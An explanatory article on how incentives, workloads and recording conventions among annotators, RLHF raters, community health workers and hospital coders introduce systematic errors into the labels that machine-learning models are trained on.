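# How the people who record and label data distort what AI learns

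## How people's records become training data

In machine learning, a program called a model works out a rule from examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs a case, such as an X-ray or a tweet, with a label, the recorded answer that the model has to predict. Many of these labels come from people. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, sampled 200 machine-learning papers from across the sciences. Of these, 141 presented a new classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, and 103 of those classifiers relied on labels that came, or very probably came, from human judgment.

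Pay rules, deadlines and shared habits can change what the people who make such entries write down. When thousands of entries are shifted in the same direction, the model learns that shift too. Researchers have closely measured some steps in this process, such as how a payment rule changes a record. They often have to infer others, especially the last step, from a trained model to its behaviour in use.

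### What a model learns from a label

Training works by repeated correction. The model produces a guess for a case, a training program compares the guess with the recorded label, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the recorded label becomes more likely next time. After enough rounds, the model's output for a new case approximates the label that the recorders would have given it. The target, meaning the fact or judgment that the label ought to capture, never enters the calculation. In symbols:

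P(label | case) = Σ P(label | target, case) × P(target | case), summed over the possible targets

The last factor is what a user wants, such as the chance that a patient has pneumonia given the X-ray. The factor before it is how often a recorder writes "pneumonia" for patients who have it and for patients who don't. Ordinary training data reveal only the left-hand side, so a model can match its labels perfectly and still reproduce the recorders' errors. Separating the two factors requires either an audit, which checks records against independent evidence of what was true, or a statistical model of recorders' errors, which relies on its own assumptions.

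Developers usually test a model by holding back part of the labelled data, training on the rest, and scoring the model on the part they held back. Geiger and colleagues point out that this makes systematic flaws in a dataset hard to find, since both parts have the same origin. If the people who recorded the data made the same mistake throughout, a model scores higher by repeating it than by giving the true answer.

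### Recorders and what shifts their entries

Frontline workers, such as nurses, hospital coders and police officers, make records as part of their jobs, and developers later use those records for machine learning. Annotators label items specifically for a dataset. They may be students, researchers, or crowdworkers paid for small online tasks through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Raters judge a model's answers, usually by picking the better of two, so that developers can train the model to give answers people like. A frontline worker's entry may determine a bill or a bonus. Annotators and raters usually have less at stake, such as whether the client accepts their work and how many items they can finish in an hour.

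Incentives distort a record when people gain more from one entry than from another. Heavy workloads distort it by encouraging shortcuts, because someone with ten seconds per item will tend to take the default option or the first plausible answer. Recording conventions are shared rules or habits about what to write down and how, set by a form, a guideline, a screen or a profession. They can distort a record even when people are honest and unhurried. If a form offers only "yes" and "no", careful people who are unsure will pick one of the two, and most will probably pick the same one. The three sources overlap, since hurried workers rely more on convention and whoever pays for the records often designs the form.

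### Random and systematic error

Skilled recorders make mistakes too. Geiger and colleagues cite research that puts the error rate of practising radiologists at about 3–5%. How such errors affect a model depends on whether they have a consistent direction. Random errors tend to cancel out when many records are combined, but systematic errors skew many entries the same way, so averaging doesn't remove them.

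Suppose five annotators each answer a yes/no question ("is there a dog in this picture?") about the same 1,000 images, and the dataset keeps the majority answer. Each annotator is wrong on 30% of the images, and one person's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority goes wrong only when at least three of the five are wrong about the same image, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

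So the dataset has about 163 wrong labels instead of 300. Eleven annotators would reduce the error rate to about 8%, and twenty-five to under 2%.

Now suppose the five people make no accidental mistakes, but all follow a guideline to answer "no" whenever something partly hides the dog, and this is the wrong answer for 300 of the images. All five get the same 300 images wrong, so the majority answer is wrong for those images too. Adding a hundred more people who follow the same guideline would not change this.

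Dataset builders often treat high agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels, which makes the problem worse. Any two of the independent annotators agree on only 58% of the images (0.7² + 0.3²), while those who share the convention agree on every one. The dataset with nearly twice as many wrong labels therefore gets a perfect agreement score. Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) warned in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* that where instructions are missing or ambiguous, annotators may all misunderstand a task in the same way, and agreement scores will not reveal it.

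This difference also affects training. When errors are independent, the right label is still the more common one for every sort of picture, so a model can learn it, though it needs more examples than it would with clean labels. Under the mistaken guideline, half-hidden dogs are always labeled "no", so more data only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. Most real datasets fall somewhere in between. Annotators tend to find the same items difficult, so their mistakes coincide more often than they would by chance, and a majority vote removes less error than the 16% figure suggests.

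### Wrong targets and honest disagreement

An accurate label can still be a poor measure of what a model is meant to predict. In their 2021 survey, Geiger and colleagues describe a US case in which a classifier was trained on the cost of patients' health care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had historically had unequal access to care, and the classifier was biased against them. The bills may have been accurate, and an audit of them would not have revealed the problem, which was the use of cost to measure illness. The labels for Amazon's abandoned hiring model were also presumably accurate records of which applicants the company's managers had hired. But as a measure of who deserved a job, they reflected years of preference for men. The model learned this preference from other details, even though its builders had left gender out.

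So whether an entry counts as an error depends on what someone claims it captures. The third possibility is that there is no single right answer to capture. If three out of five people find a joke offensive, the other two are not necessarily wrong.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts such cases by the annotators' role. Annotators may be applying the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Any departure from the designers' view is then a mistake, and the designers may overrule it. Annotators may instead be supplying evidence. Majority voting is defensible if the evidence concerns a fact, for much the same reason as in the dog example, but if it concerns what a community thinks, the three-to-two split is the finding and a majority vote discards it. Finally, annotators may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how a system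 should behave. A vote then makes the decision, and the people who lose it have made no error. Coyne adds that agreement scores make sense only when annotators stand in for the designers or supply evidence about facts.

Developers seldom state which of these jobs they have in mind, which makes disagreement in their data hard to interpret. Some answers may also express no view at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the wording. In two datasets of raters' judgments, they found that inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13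 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of which annotators to keep therefore matters a great deal, but these results do not show that the remaining annotators were closer to the truth, since a person can be consistently wrong.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The third kind of recorder is the person who rates chatbot answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce answers that human raters are likely to prefer. It suits qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which nobody can define precisely but most people can recognise when comparing two answers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) starts the process with a language model that can already follow a user's instructions, and three steps follow.

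In the first, raters read a prompt with two or more answers from the model and choose the one they prefer. Early projects collected between 50,000 and 200,000 of these comparisons, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI companies have published about this work. Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2.

In the second step developers fit a reward model, a separate model that gives every answer a score. Most early projects used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the scores to the raters' choices:

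P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Fitting means searching for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. The reward model's scores replace human ratings in this step, and no rater reads the new answers.

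The scores are the only part of the formula that can reflect the raters' choices, so errors in those choices affect the scores. Random errors and consistent biases again have different effects. If raters reverse 20% of their choices at random, a true lead of two points shrinks to about one, but the better answer stays ahead. If tired raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the fitted scores give the longer answer a lead of about 0.4 points, and the third step trains the model to write longer answers. Later training can amplify this bias well beyond its size in the raters' choices.

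The 20% figure is plausible, since *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites several studies that put the noise in many preference datasets above that level. But this literature uses "noise" loosely. When researchers estimate it from disagreement between raters, it includes honest differences of taste as well as mistakes.

Many developers now use direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on raters' comparisons, so the raters' choices still influence it. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Chalkidis found that models now generate much of the training data, and most of it for Llama 3.

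### What developers report about the people who label

To judge which distortions a dataset is likely to contain, a reader needs to know who labelled it, what the labellers were told and how they were paid. Three surveys have counted how often papers report these details. The 2020 study by Geiger and colleagues looked at papers that classified tweets, and their 2021 study looked at a random sample of papers across disciplines; the table covers only papers in which people made new labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger set of language-processing papers and counted each labelling task separately.

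| Sample | Survey | Silent on who labelled | Silent on training | Silent on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 papers classifying tweets | Geiger and colleagues | 24% | 85% | All 11 papers that used crowdworkers |
| 45 papers across disciplines, 2013–2018 | Geiger and colleagues | 42% | 84% | 69% |
| 2,667 tasks in 1,603 language-processing papers, 2018–2025 | Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 10% | 81% | 44% |

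Reporting has improved, most clearly on pay. In the largest survey, the share of tasks with no information on pay fell from 62.5% in 2018–2021 to 36.7% in 2022–2025. Reporting on annotators' training has changed much less. Only 34% of tasks came with annotation guidelines that others could consult, a serious gap because mistaken conventions would be easiest to spot there. Papers in which people judged a model's output, the work closest to that of RLHF raters, gave less detail than papers that built datasets.

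These numbers are uncertain. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching for words such as "annotator", which may favour authors who take the subject seriously. They used a language model to extract the details, and it matched a set of carefully checked answers roughly 80% of the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other. Annotators may also have been trained even when a paper doesn't mention it, and some simple tasks hardly need training. Still, gaps in documentation carry over when datasets are reused. In the 2021 survey, 58 of the 103 papers with human labels relied entirely on existing datasets, so later users probably couldn't find out what the original builders had failed to write down.

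Companies that build chatbots, by contrast, disclose less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores the largest developers each year, found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the areas where companies disclosed least. Part of that drop may come from new questions and newly included companies. Chalkidis found a similar decline in the documents for six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their raters or their rating procedures in some detail in 2022 and 2023, and then largely stopped. In the documents released with GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025, the companies do not explain whether or how they used human comparisons.

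## Community health workers' reports in Pakistan and India

Outsiders can seldom check a label against what happened, but an auditor can check a report of a household visit by going to the house and asking whether the health worker came. Khan and Mustafi (2026), in *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data*, organised such checks for Pakistan's Lady Health Workers, who visit the households in an assigned area and record pregnancies, vaccinations and details of children's health. Officials use these reports to plan vaccine drives, medicine stocks and health policy, but rarely verify them.

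### False reports before the deadline

The study covered one six-day working week in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province. Workers listed each visit and its date on paper. Independent auditors then went to a random sample of the listed households, and the researchers matched each result to the worker's report. The trial's public registry entry, *Financial Incentives and Dishonesty* (Khan, 2026), gives a limit of six audited reports per worker.

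Auditors could not confirm about 35% of the visits that workers on their usual terms reported. The unconfirmed share rose from about 10% on Monday to 27% on Wednesday, 56% on Friday and 65% on Saturday. A supervisor who only counted reports would have missed this rise. Workers claimed fewer visits on Monday, then about 6.5 a day from Tuesday onwards, of which only about two could be confirmed by Saturday.

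Khan and Mustafi think the main cause is procrastination. A worker who puts off visits early in the week has more left than she can manage by Friday, so she invents some. The researchers had measured each worker's present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to avoiding effort now, by asking people to split a tedious task between an earlier and a later date. Present-biased people postpone more of the task when the earlier date is today. False reports rose most steeply among the most present-biased workers. This fits the explanation, though a workload too large for the week would also leave a backlog. Similar pressure could arise wherever people must fill a quota by a deadline, including among crowdworkers paid by the item and chatbot raters working against a timer.

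An unconfirmed visit may still have happened. In a Zimbabwean programme that paid for circumcisions, verifiers could reach only 45% of the patients on record, and could not validate 17% of those they interviewed. According to *A results to action framework for community verification*, most of the verifiers suspected staff of inventing data but had hard evidence only against patients. Some of the 35% in Pakistan may be real visits that someone in the household forgot or never knew about. But that would not explain the rise during the week, since people should remember Saturday's visit at least as well as Monday's.

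### Paying for each reported visit

Khan and Mustafi then tested whether a different form of pay would reduce false reports. They randomly assigned 175 present-biased workers to three groups. In each group, a worker who reported six visits a day earned about 500 Pakistani rupees.

| Arm | Fixed payment | Payment per reported visit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual terms | 500 rupees | None |
| Uniform | 200 rupees | 8.3 rupees |
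| Front-loaded | 200 rupees | 12.5 rupees in the first three days, 4.2 in the last three |

The bonuses covered up to 36 visits. Neither depended on the audits, so an invented visit earned as much as a real one. Even so, the share of claimed visits that were false in the later part of the week fell under both bonuses, and the drop under the uniform bonus was statistically significant. Over the whole week, workers on the usual terms made about 26 genuine visits each. Workers made about four more under the uniform bonus and about two more under the front-loaded one. The researchers estimated these totals by applying the audit results to all the visits that workers claimed.

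It isn't clear why this worked. Khan and Mustafi suggest that a uniform rate makes honest reporting more attractive near the deadline, but it rewards dishonest reporting just as much. The cap may be part of the reason, because workers already claimed about 36 visits a week and most had little to gain from inventing more.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the published figures conflict. Khan and Mustafi say the late-week false share in the uniform arm fell from 56% to 42% in some places and to 45% in another. They give 41% for the front-loaded arm, yet describe this as the smaller fall. The rise in visits under the front-loaded bonus is either 8% or 9.8%. These figures cannot be reconciled without a full paper, and Khan's website lists the study only as work in progress. The differences between the conflicting figures are also too small for the study to detect reliably. With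 about 58 workers per arm and at most six audits each, the late-week share in one arm probably rests on fewer than 200 audits, and could be off by seven points or more either way. Khan registered the trial only in July 2026, after these results came out, so the registry entry does not show which outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance.

Elsewhere, paying for recorded services seems to have encouraged fabrication. *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing* describes several cases, including one in Burkina Faso where a researcher watched a birth attendant fill in the charts for two past deliveries, one of them from a day when she had been at a wedding in another city. The Zimbabwean programme paid more for patients in a target age range, and *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results* reports that those patients'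 records failed verification more often. The Pakistani bonus was capped and lasted a week, and workers might respond differently to a permanent one once they had learned that nobody checks. In an earlier experiment with Pakistani health workers, Khan found that financial incentives improved only the task they rewarded, so a bonus for visits may not improve the accuracy of what workers record during them.

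### Healthy-looking records in Rajasthan

*Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare* (Karunasena, Ambiya and colleagues, 2021) examines the accuracy of records kept by auxiliary nurse midwives in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The researchers worked with Khushi Baby, an Indian non-profit organisation. The midwives are government employees who hold camps in villages, usually on Thursdays, where they examine pregnant women and infants. Each looks after about 200 people and also has duties for other health programmes.

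The records contained three suspicious patterns. Blood pressure readings clustered on round, healthy values, and fewer pregnant women were recorded with high blood pressure than doctors would expect. When Karunasena and colleagues sorted the workers' monthly records into three groups, about 70% of the readings in one group were exactly 120/80 or 110/70, against about 11% in the other two. Workers recorded most urine results as "normal", but many camps had no private bathroom, and workers there often had not asked for a sample. The state's database also contained fewer than half of the maternal and child deaths that officials would expect.

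All three errors make mothers and children look healthier than they are, so combining the records of many workers does not cancel them out. A normal result is a safe guess for a worker who cannot do a test, because most patients are healthy. Deaths may instead go unrecorded because workers are under pressure to keep mortality figures low. For *When is Machine Learning Data Good?* (2022), Thakkar, Ismail and colleagues interviewed senior health workers, including nurse midwives, who were responsible for keeping infant mortality low in their villages and received warnings from medical officers when the figures looked bad.

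### Scoring workers from their own records

Karunasena and colleagues had no audits, so they lacked a list of true and false entries to train a detector on. They built a "diligence score" from the records alone, in three steps.

The first step applies 11 rules supplied by Khushi Baby. Each rule produces a percentage for one worker in one month. Five measure known bad habits, for example by calculating the share of blood pressure readings that are exactly 120/80 or 110/70. The other six detect contradictions, such as when a worker enters "no equipment available" for some patients' fetal heart rates but gives readings for others at the same camp.

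In the second step, the researchers compare each of a worker's percentages with those of all workers in all earlier months. They draw a smooth curve through the past percentages and measure how much of it lies on the better side of her figure. If her blood pressure percentage is worse than 80% of past figures, she gets 0.8 for that rule. This score is a rank, though the researchers call it a probability of non-diligence. They chose a relative measure because some tests are hard for everyone in an area, for instance when equipment is scarce.

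The worker now has 11 numbers between 0 and 1. The third step treats them as the coordinates of a point and calculates its distance from zero, which would be a perfect record:

score = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₁²)

Higher scores are worse, and the maximum is √11, or about 3.3. A worker who is average on every rule, with 0.5 on each, scores 1.66. A worker with 0.9 on four rules and 0.2 on the other seven has a lower average but scores 1.88, because squaring gives extra weight to the rules on which she does badly.

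Simpler methods failed. With fixed thresholds, every worker broke at least one rule and none broke all 11, so the researchers had to flag either everybody or nobody. A standard anomaly detector, a program that looks for unusual records, picked out workers whose scores were about the same as everyone else's. Such programs rely on most of the data being sound, and here a large share was bad.

A relative score has a milder form of the same weakness. If all the workers invented readings at the same rate, their scores would all be near the middle, and nobody could tell from those scores whether 5% or 95% of the readings were real.

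### The field test

In February and March 2021, Khushi Baby sent field monitors to watch randomly chosen workers for a week each. After discarding one set of contradictory answers, the researchers had 36 observations to compare with the scores. The monitors' assessments matched the scores for 24 workers (67%), of whom 11 were rated diligent and 13 not diligent. The score flagged six workers whom the monitors considered diligent, and did not flag six whom the monitors considered not diligent.

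The researchers then looked again at the six workers whom only the score had flagged. Each had broken at least one of the rules during the week of observation, so the researchers concluded that the monitors had missed something. They added these six cases (17%) to the 67% and got a success rate of about 84%.

This higher figure is weak evidence because the score is calculated from the same rules, so a worker with a bad score would be expected to have broken some of them. All six had broken one or both of two rules that the researchers almost set aside as uninformative because workers differed so little on them. Even the 67% is modest, since two methods that each flagged 19 of the 36 workers at random would agree on about half of them. Khushi Baby's website nevertheless gives 84% as the result of validation against "objective field observations", and describes an extended version that provides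 officials with a score for each health worker.

The monitors also saw problems that nobody could have found in the records. One worker filled in all her urine results from past experience without testing anyone. Her entries looked plausible, so none of the rules caught them. The score works best on carelessly invented data, and workers who understood it could avoid detection by varying the numbers they made up. Khushi Baby keeps most of the rules confidential.

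### What counts as good data

Thakkar and colleagues' interviews help explain how entries like these reach a model. In 2020 they spoke to 46 people who handle public health data in India: 23 frontline workers, 13 data stewards who type up and compile the workers' records, and 10 machine-learning developers.

The frontline workers saw their records mainly as proof that they had done their work. They were paid for each completed task, and senior officers inspected their registers on surprise visits. One worker said hers had to be "tip-top" and complete because of these inspections. The workers took more care with data they used themselves. Most handwrote lists of people due for a vaccination or check-up, and even those with a tablet checked its list against a handwritten one.

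Data stewards needed complete, legible forms to produce reports for the government. Most had no direct contact with the health workers and did not know what happened to the data afterwards. Developers wanted consistent tables with many variables and verified labels, and preferred datasets that would make their models more accurate. They often had no say in data collection.

Together, these standards can give the worker, the steward and the developer a reason to prefer an invented result to a blank. If a urine test was never done but the worker writes "normal", her register is complete, the steward can compile it and the developer gets a usable row. If she leaves the box empty, she looks negligent, the steward has a gap to deal with and the developer may delete the row. Thakkar and colleagues found that developers removed incomplete rows, but they did not follow individual entries through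 the system, so how often the standards have this effect is unknown.

Deleting incomplete rows also removes some groups more than others. Workers had trouble reaching remote or unsafe places, and workers from oppressed castes struggled to gain entry to upper-caste homes. Some marginalised communities distrusted the workers. Developers saw the blank fields but not the reasons for them, and a model trained on the remaining rows would mostly reflect the families who were easiest to visit.

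### Errors that look like carelessness

Thakkar and colleagues reject the view, often expressed by the stewards and developers, that lazy or unmotivated workers were to blame for bad data. Many of the gaps they heard about came from workers protecting people's privacy. Women told the workers about missed periods, domestic abuse and partners who drank, and the workers memorised this information instead of writing it on a form. A developer looking for signs of domestic abuse in such data would find few, and might wrongly conclude that it was rare.

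Workload caused other errors. Frontline workers filled in overlapping forms for many programmes, and some received about $14 a month for COVID-19 surveys of a hundred houses a day. One worker avoided returning to the same house too often, so as not to impose on the family. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that repeated demands for the same information led some workers to make up answers.

In *Identifying Gaps in Mobile Data Collection by Frontline Health Workers in Bangladesh*, Patwary and Islam (2025) found similar problems at BRAC, a large non-profit whose health workers enter data on phones. In a sample of 388 households, 84% of records lacked a national identity or birth registration number, 77% lacked a phone number and 38% lacked the household's financial status. The 24 workers they interviewed generally knew what the forms required. But men were often out in the fields when the workers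 visited, and the women at home could not give a number or did not want to. Some families understated how much land they owned to qualify for benefits, and others could only guess people's ages. Workers without an internet connection wrote on paper and typed the data in later, and some entries never appeared in the online system.

These causes have different effects on a model. A lost connection probably removes records from remote areas more often than from towns. Understated land is a systematic error that even a conscientious worker would pass on. Patwary and Islam counted missing and irregular values but did not check the remaining answers independently, so they could not say how many were wrong.

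Faulty equipment can make a careful worker look unreliable too. Analysts from the non-profits DataKind and Medic examined 7.7 million records made by BRAC's health workers in Uganda for *Pathways to Increasing Trust in Public Health Data*, in the magazine CHANCE. Only 60% of the workers had a median temperature reading in the normal range of 36.8 to 38.0°C, and the analysts suspect that some carried miscalibrated thermometers. Taking more readings with the same thermometer would not correct the error. In Rajasthan, monitors saw haemoglobin values that looked rounded, then discovered that workers were reading them from colour strips, on which they could only distinguish steps of two. Karunasena and colleagues changed their rule to allow for this. They had already dropped six rules from an early version after field staff rejected its results. Three of these measured whether patients had gone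 for tests at a health centre, which the workers did not control.

### From false visits to a trained model

Suppose a health department trains a model to predict which households have been visited, using 100 reports from the end of the week. If 60 are false, a share close to the one in Pakistan, all 100 households are labeled "visited" when only 40 were. The model learns that families like these receive visits, so a department using it to find neglected households would miss the other 60. Collecting 1,000 such reports would not fix the problem, because 600 would be false. Telling the model which day each report came from would not help either, because the label is "visited" whatever the day.

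An audit could correct the total number of visits. If auditors checked 50 of the late-week reports and confirmed 20, developers could treat each such report as 40% likely to be true. But they still would not know which families nobody had visited. If workers mostly invented visits to distant houses, as seems likely when time is short, the model would overestimate coverage most in the places hardest to reach.

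Karunasena and colleagues suggest using their diligence score to give some workers' data more weight in prediction models. This could reduce the worst records' influence, but ranking workers cannot supply the 40%. A project in Pakistan starts with an audit instead. Mustafa Naseem of the University of Michigan planned to check 2,000 vaccination records in the field and use machine learning to find others that workers may have falsified, according to the Gates Foundation's *Using Data-Driven Algorithms to Detect False Data Entries*.

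No deployed model is publicly known to have learned an error of this kind. The evidence from Pakistan links deadlines and pay to false records, but the step from those records to a model's errors is an inference from how training works. The closest thing to direct evidence is a developer's complaint, in an interview with Thakkar and colleagues, that poor data made predictions of high-risk pregnancies "totally off". The developer was talking mainly about missing blood and urine results, and it is unclear whether anyone was using the model.

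Khushi Baby has also trained a model to predict malnutrition in infants. Its entry on MIT Solve, a platform for social enterprises, describes training data on 30,000 people in rural Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, and a system that sends ranked predictions to health workers' phones. Workers collected the data through the organisation's own platform, so the data may well include invented readings. Checking whether these affected the predictions would require independently weighing and measuring a sample of the children, and no such check appears to have been published.

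## Hospital diagnosis codes written for payment

Most hospital diagnosis codes start with a real patient and a real illness, unlike the invented visits in Pakistan. But in many health systems the codes determine how much money a hospital or insurer receives, and this affects which illnesses people record. Developers use the codes widely in medical machine learning, as information about a patient and as labels.

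### From the doctor's note to the training set

Suppose a patient goes into hospital with an irregular heartbeat. The doctor writes notes on the symptoms, tests and treatment. After the patient goes home, a coder reads the notes and translates them into codes from the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's standard list. In a US hospital, software uses these codes to assign the stay to a payment group, which determines the bill. Later an engineer copies the codes into a research database, and a researcher turns them into a table that records "irregular heartbeat" as yes or no.

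Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, describe what a table of diagnosis codes leaves out. A code usually has no time attached, so a developer can't tell whether a patient's kidneys failed before admission or a week later. Some codes stand for illnesses that doctors considered but never confirmed. The codes for an emergency visit may cover only the complaint that brought the patient in, while those for a longer stay often include chronic illnesses too. Drawing on their work predicting bloodstream infections at a Belgian hospital, Albu and colleagues advise developers to learn how a hospital assigns codes before using them as labels.

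### Why hospitals record too much or too little

Since 1984 Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, has paid hospitals a fixed amount for each stay, whatever the hospital spends on the patient. The amount depends on which of about 500 diagnosis-related groups the stay belongs to. Dafny (2003), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, sets out the formula. Without its adjustments for teaching hospitals and hospitals with many poor patients, it is

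payment = the hospital's base rate × the group's weight

Between 1985 and 1996 the weights ranged from 0.09 for an allergic reaction to 22.8 for a liver transplant. Smaller differences matter more for coding. In 1988 a stay for an irregular heartbeat had a weight of 0.59 without complications and 0.85 with them. Recording a complication therefore raised the payment by 44%, even if the treatment stayed the same.

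Paying hospitals by diagnosis rewards upcoding, which means recording a more serious or better-paid diagnosis than the patient's condition supports. Upcoding is also risky, because government reviewers audit hospitals' coding and can fine or prosecute those that cheat. Dafny points out that a hospital would struggle to pass off bronchitis as a heart transplant. Whether a patient had a complication is easier to dispute. A former manager at Columbia/HCA, the largest for-profit hospital chain, reported that the company rewarded managers for moving patients into the better-paid "with complications" groups.

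Hospitals also leave out some diagnoses. The official US guidelines tell coders to add a secondary diagnosis only if it affected the patient's care, for example by requiring treatment or a longer stay. Coders leave out an abnormal laboratory result unless the clinician has indicated that it matters. These rules make sense for billing, because a bill should reflect the resources a patient used. But a developer who treats a missing code as "no disease" will train the model on data that labels patients with untreated anaemia as not having it.

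Recording diagnoses also takes work. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin studied a 2007 reform that required hospitals to document patients' conditions in more detail. Electronic records probably made this documentation easier, and hospitals that had them increased their use of the best-paid codes more than hospitals that didn't.

Upcoding and under-coding cause opposite errors, which don't cancel out in a model because they usually affect different diseases. A hospital may record too many complications that bring higher payments and too few cases of mild anaemia. A model trained on its codes would then overestimate how common those complications are and underestimate the rate of mild anaemia.

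### What hospitals did when prices changed

Medicare pays more for illnesses that cost more to treat, so comparing well-paid diagnoses with badly paid ones would not show whether payment changes coding. Dafny instead studied a rule change that altered prices for a different reason. Many payment groups came in pairs for the same illness. Until 1988, the better-paid group in each pair took patients who had complications or were aged 70 or over. Government analysts then found that, among patients without complications, hospitals charged only 4% more for older patients than for younger ones, whereas complications raised charges by 30%. Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the weights that set each group's payment. On average, the better-paid group's weight rose by 11.3% and the other group's fell by 6.2%, so hospitals gained more from recording a complication.

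The change affected 95 pairs of groups, which covered 43% of Medicare admissions. Another 283 groups had no age rule before the change and served as a comparison. Using a 20% sample of Medicare stays from 1985 to 1991, Dafny found that the average payment weight in the paired groups rose by about 7% relative to the others. Some of this increase came from mistakes in Medicare's recalculation, so Dafny separately estimated the effects of those mistakes, of sicker patients and of upcoding.

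Upcoding brought hospitals an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. Hospitals upcoded more for illnesses where a complication added more to the payment, and for-profit hospitals upcoded the most. Sicker patients alone would be unlikely to produce an increase that followed the price differences so closely. Hospitals generally did not keep patients in the affected groups longer, operate on them more often or use more intensive care, although spending did rise for illnesses where most admissions were planned.

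Before 1988, a complication made no difference to the payment for a patient over 69, so hospitals had little reason to record it. Some of the complications they later began to record in these patients were probably real. But studies that checked the medical notes found a good deal of upcoding. In one that Dafny cites, expert coders reviewed records from 1986 and 1987 and attributed a third of the rise in average payment weights to upcoding, though with a large margin of error.

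### Private Medicare plans

More than half of eligible people now get their Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a set amount for each member. It pays more for members with higher risk scores, which depend partly on their recorded diagnoses. In traditional Medicare, diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors and other providers. The same person may therefore have more recorded diagnoses in a private plan.

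Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, measured this difference by tracking how the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county changed as more people joined private plans. They could not simply compare the two groups of patients, because healthier people may choose private plans. Switching plans should not change the health of the county as a whole, so a higher average points to a difference in coding. If a tenth of the people switched and the county's average rose by 1%, the private plans would be giving them scores about 10% higher. Geruso and Layton estimated the real difference at 6% to 16%. The method assumes that the county's health did not change for some other reason as enrolment grew.

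*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the latest official estimate. In 2024, private plans' risk scores were about 14% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. MedPAC projects a gap of 10% for 2026, mainly because a new formula for the scores reduces the effect of differences in coding. It projects that after a 5.9% cut required by law, the scores will still be about 4% too high, which will cost Medicare $22 billion. The gap varies widely among insurers. In 2024, eight organisations had scores more than 20% above the traditional level, while 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the required cut.

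Insurers say they are recording real illnesses more completely. Better Medicare Alliance's *Coding Practices and Adjustments in Medicare Advantage* (2022) argues that accurate diagnoses help plans understand what their members need. In *Memo*, the same group's Buck (2026) cites a much lower estimate of the coding gap, 1.5% to 2%, from leaders of the agency that runs Medicare. But this figure appears to come from an analysis, discussed on a Health Affairs podcast, of how large the 2022 gap would have been under later rules. If so, it is an estimate of what the new rules could achieve, not of how plans coded at the time.

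MedPAC agrees that some of the gap comes from fuller records and some from fraud, and says the available data are often not enough to tell the two apart. Private plans' codes are the better labels for training a model if the extra diagnoses are real, but traditional Medicare's are better if they are false. Either way, a model trained on both sets of codes could learn to treat membership in a private plan as a sign of illness.

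### Checking codes against laboratory results

For some illnesses, a blood test can show whether a code is missing. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared codes with laboratory results at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and Stanford's children's hospital in California. The study covered about 59,000 admissions in Toronto and 25,000 at Stanford between 2018 and 2022. The table gives the share of admissions with at least one abnormal test, and the share with a matching diagnosis code, for five of the seven conditions studied.

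| Condition | Abnormal test, Toronto | Abnormal test, Stanford | Code, Toronto | Code, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 7.7% | 9.2% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| High potassium | 9.2% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Low platelets | 18.0% | 15.6% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Anaemia | 25.0% | 42.6% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Low neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) | 7.2% | 7.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% |

Judging by the codes, acute kidney injury was about 15 times as common at Stanford, but the rates based on tests differed only slightly. Across all the comparisons, which included adults at Stanford, an average of only 20% of admissions with an abnormal result had the corresponding code. Of the admissions without an abnormal result, 98% had no code. A code was therefore fairly good evidence that a patient had the condition, but a missing code was weak evidence that the patient didn't.

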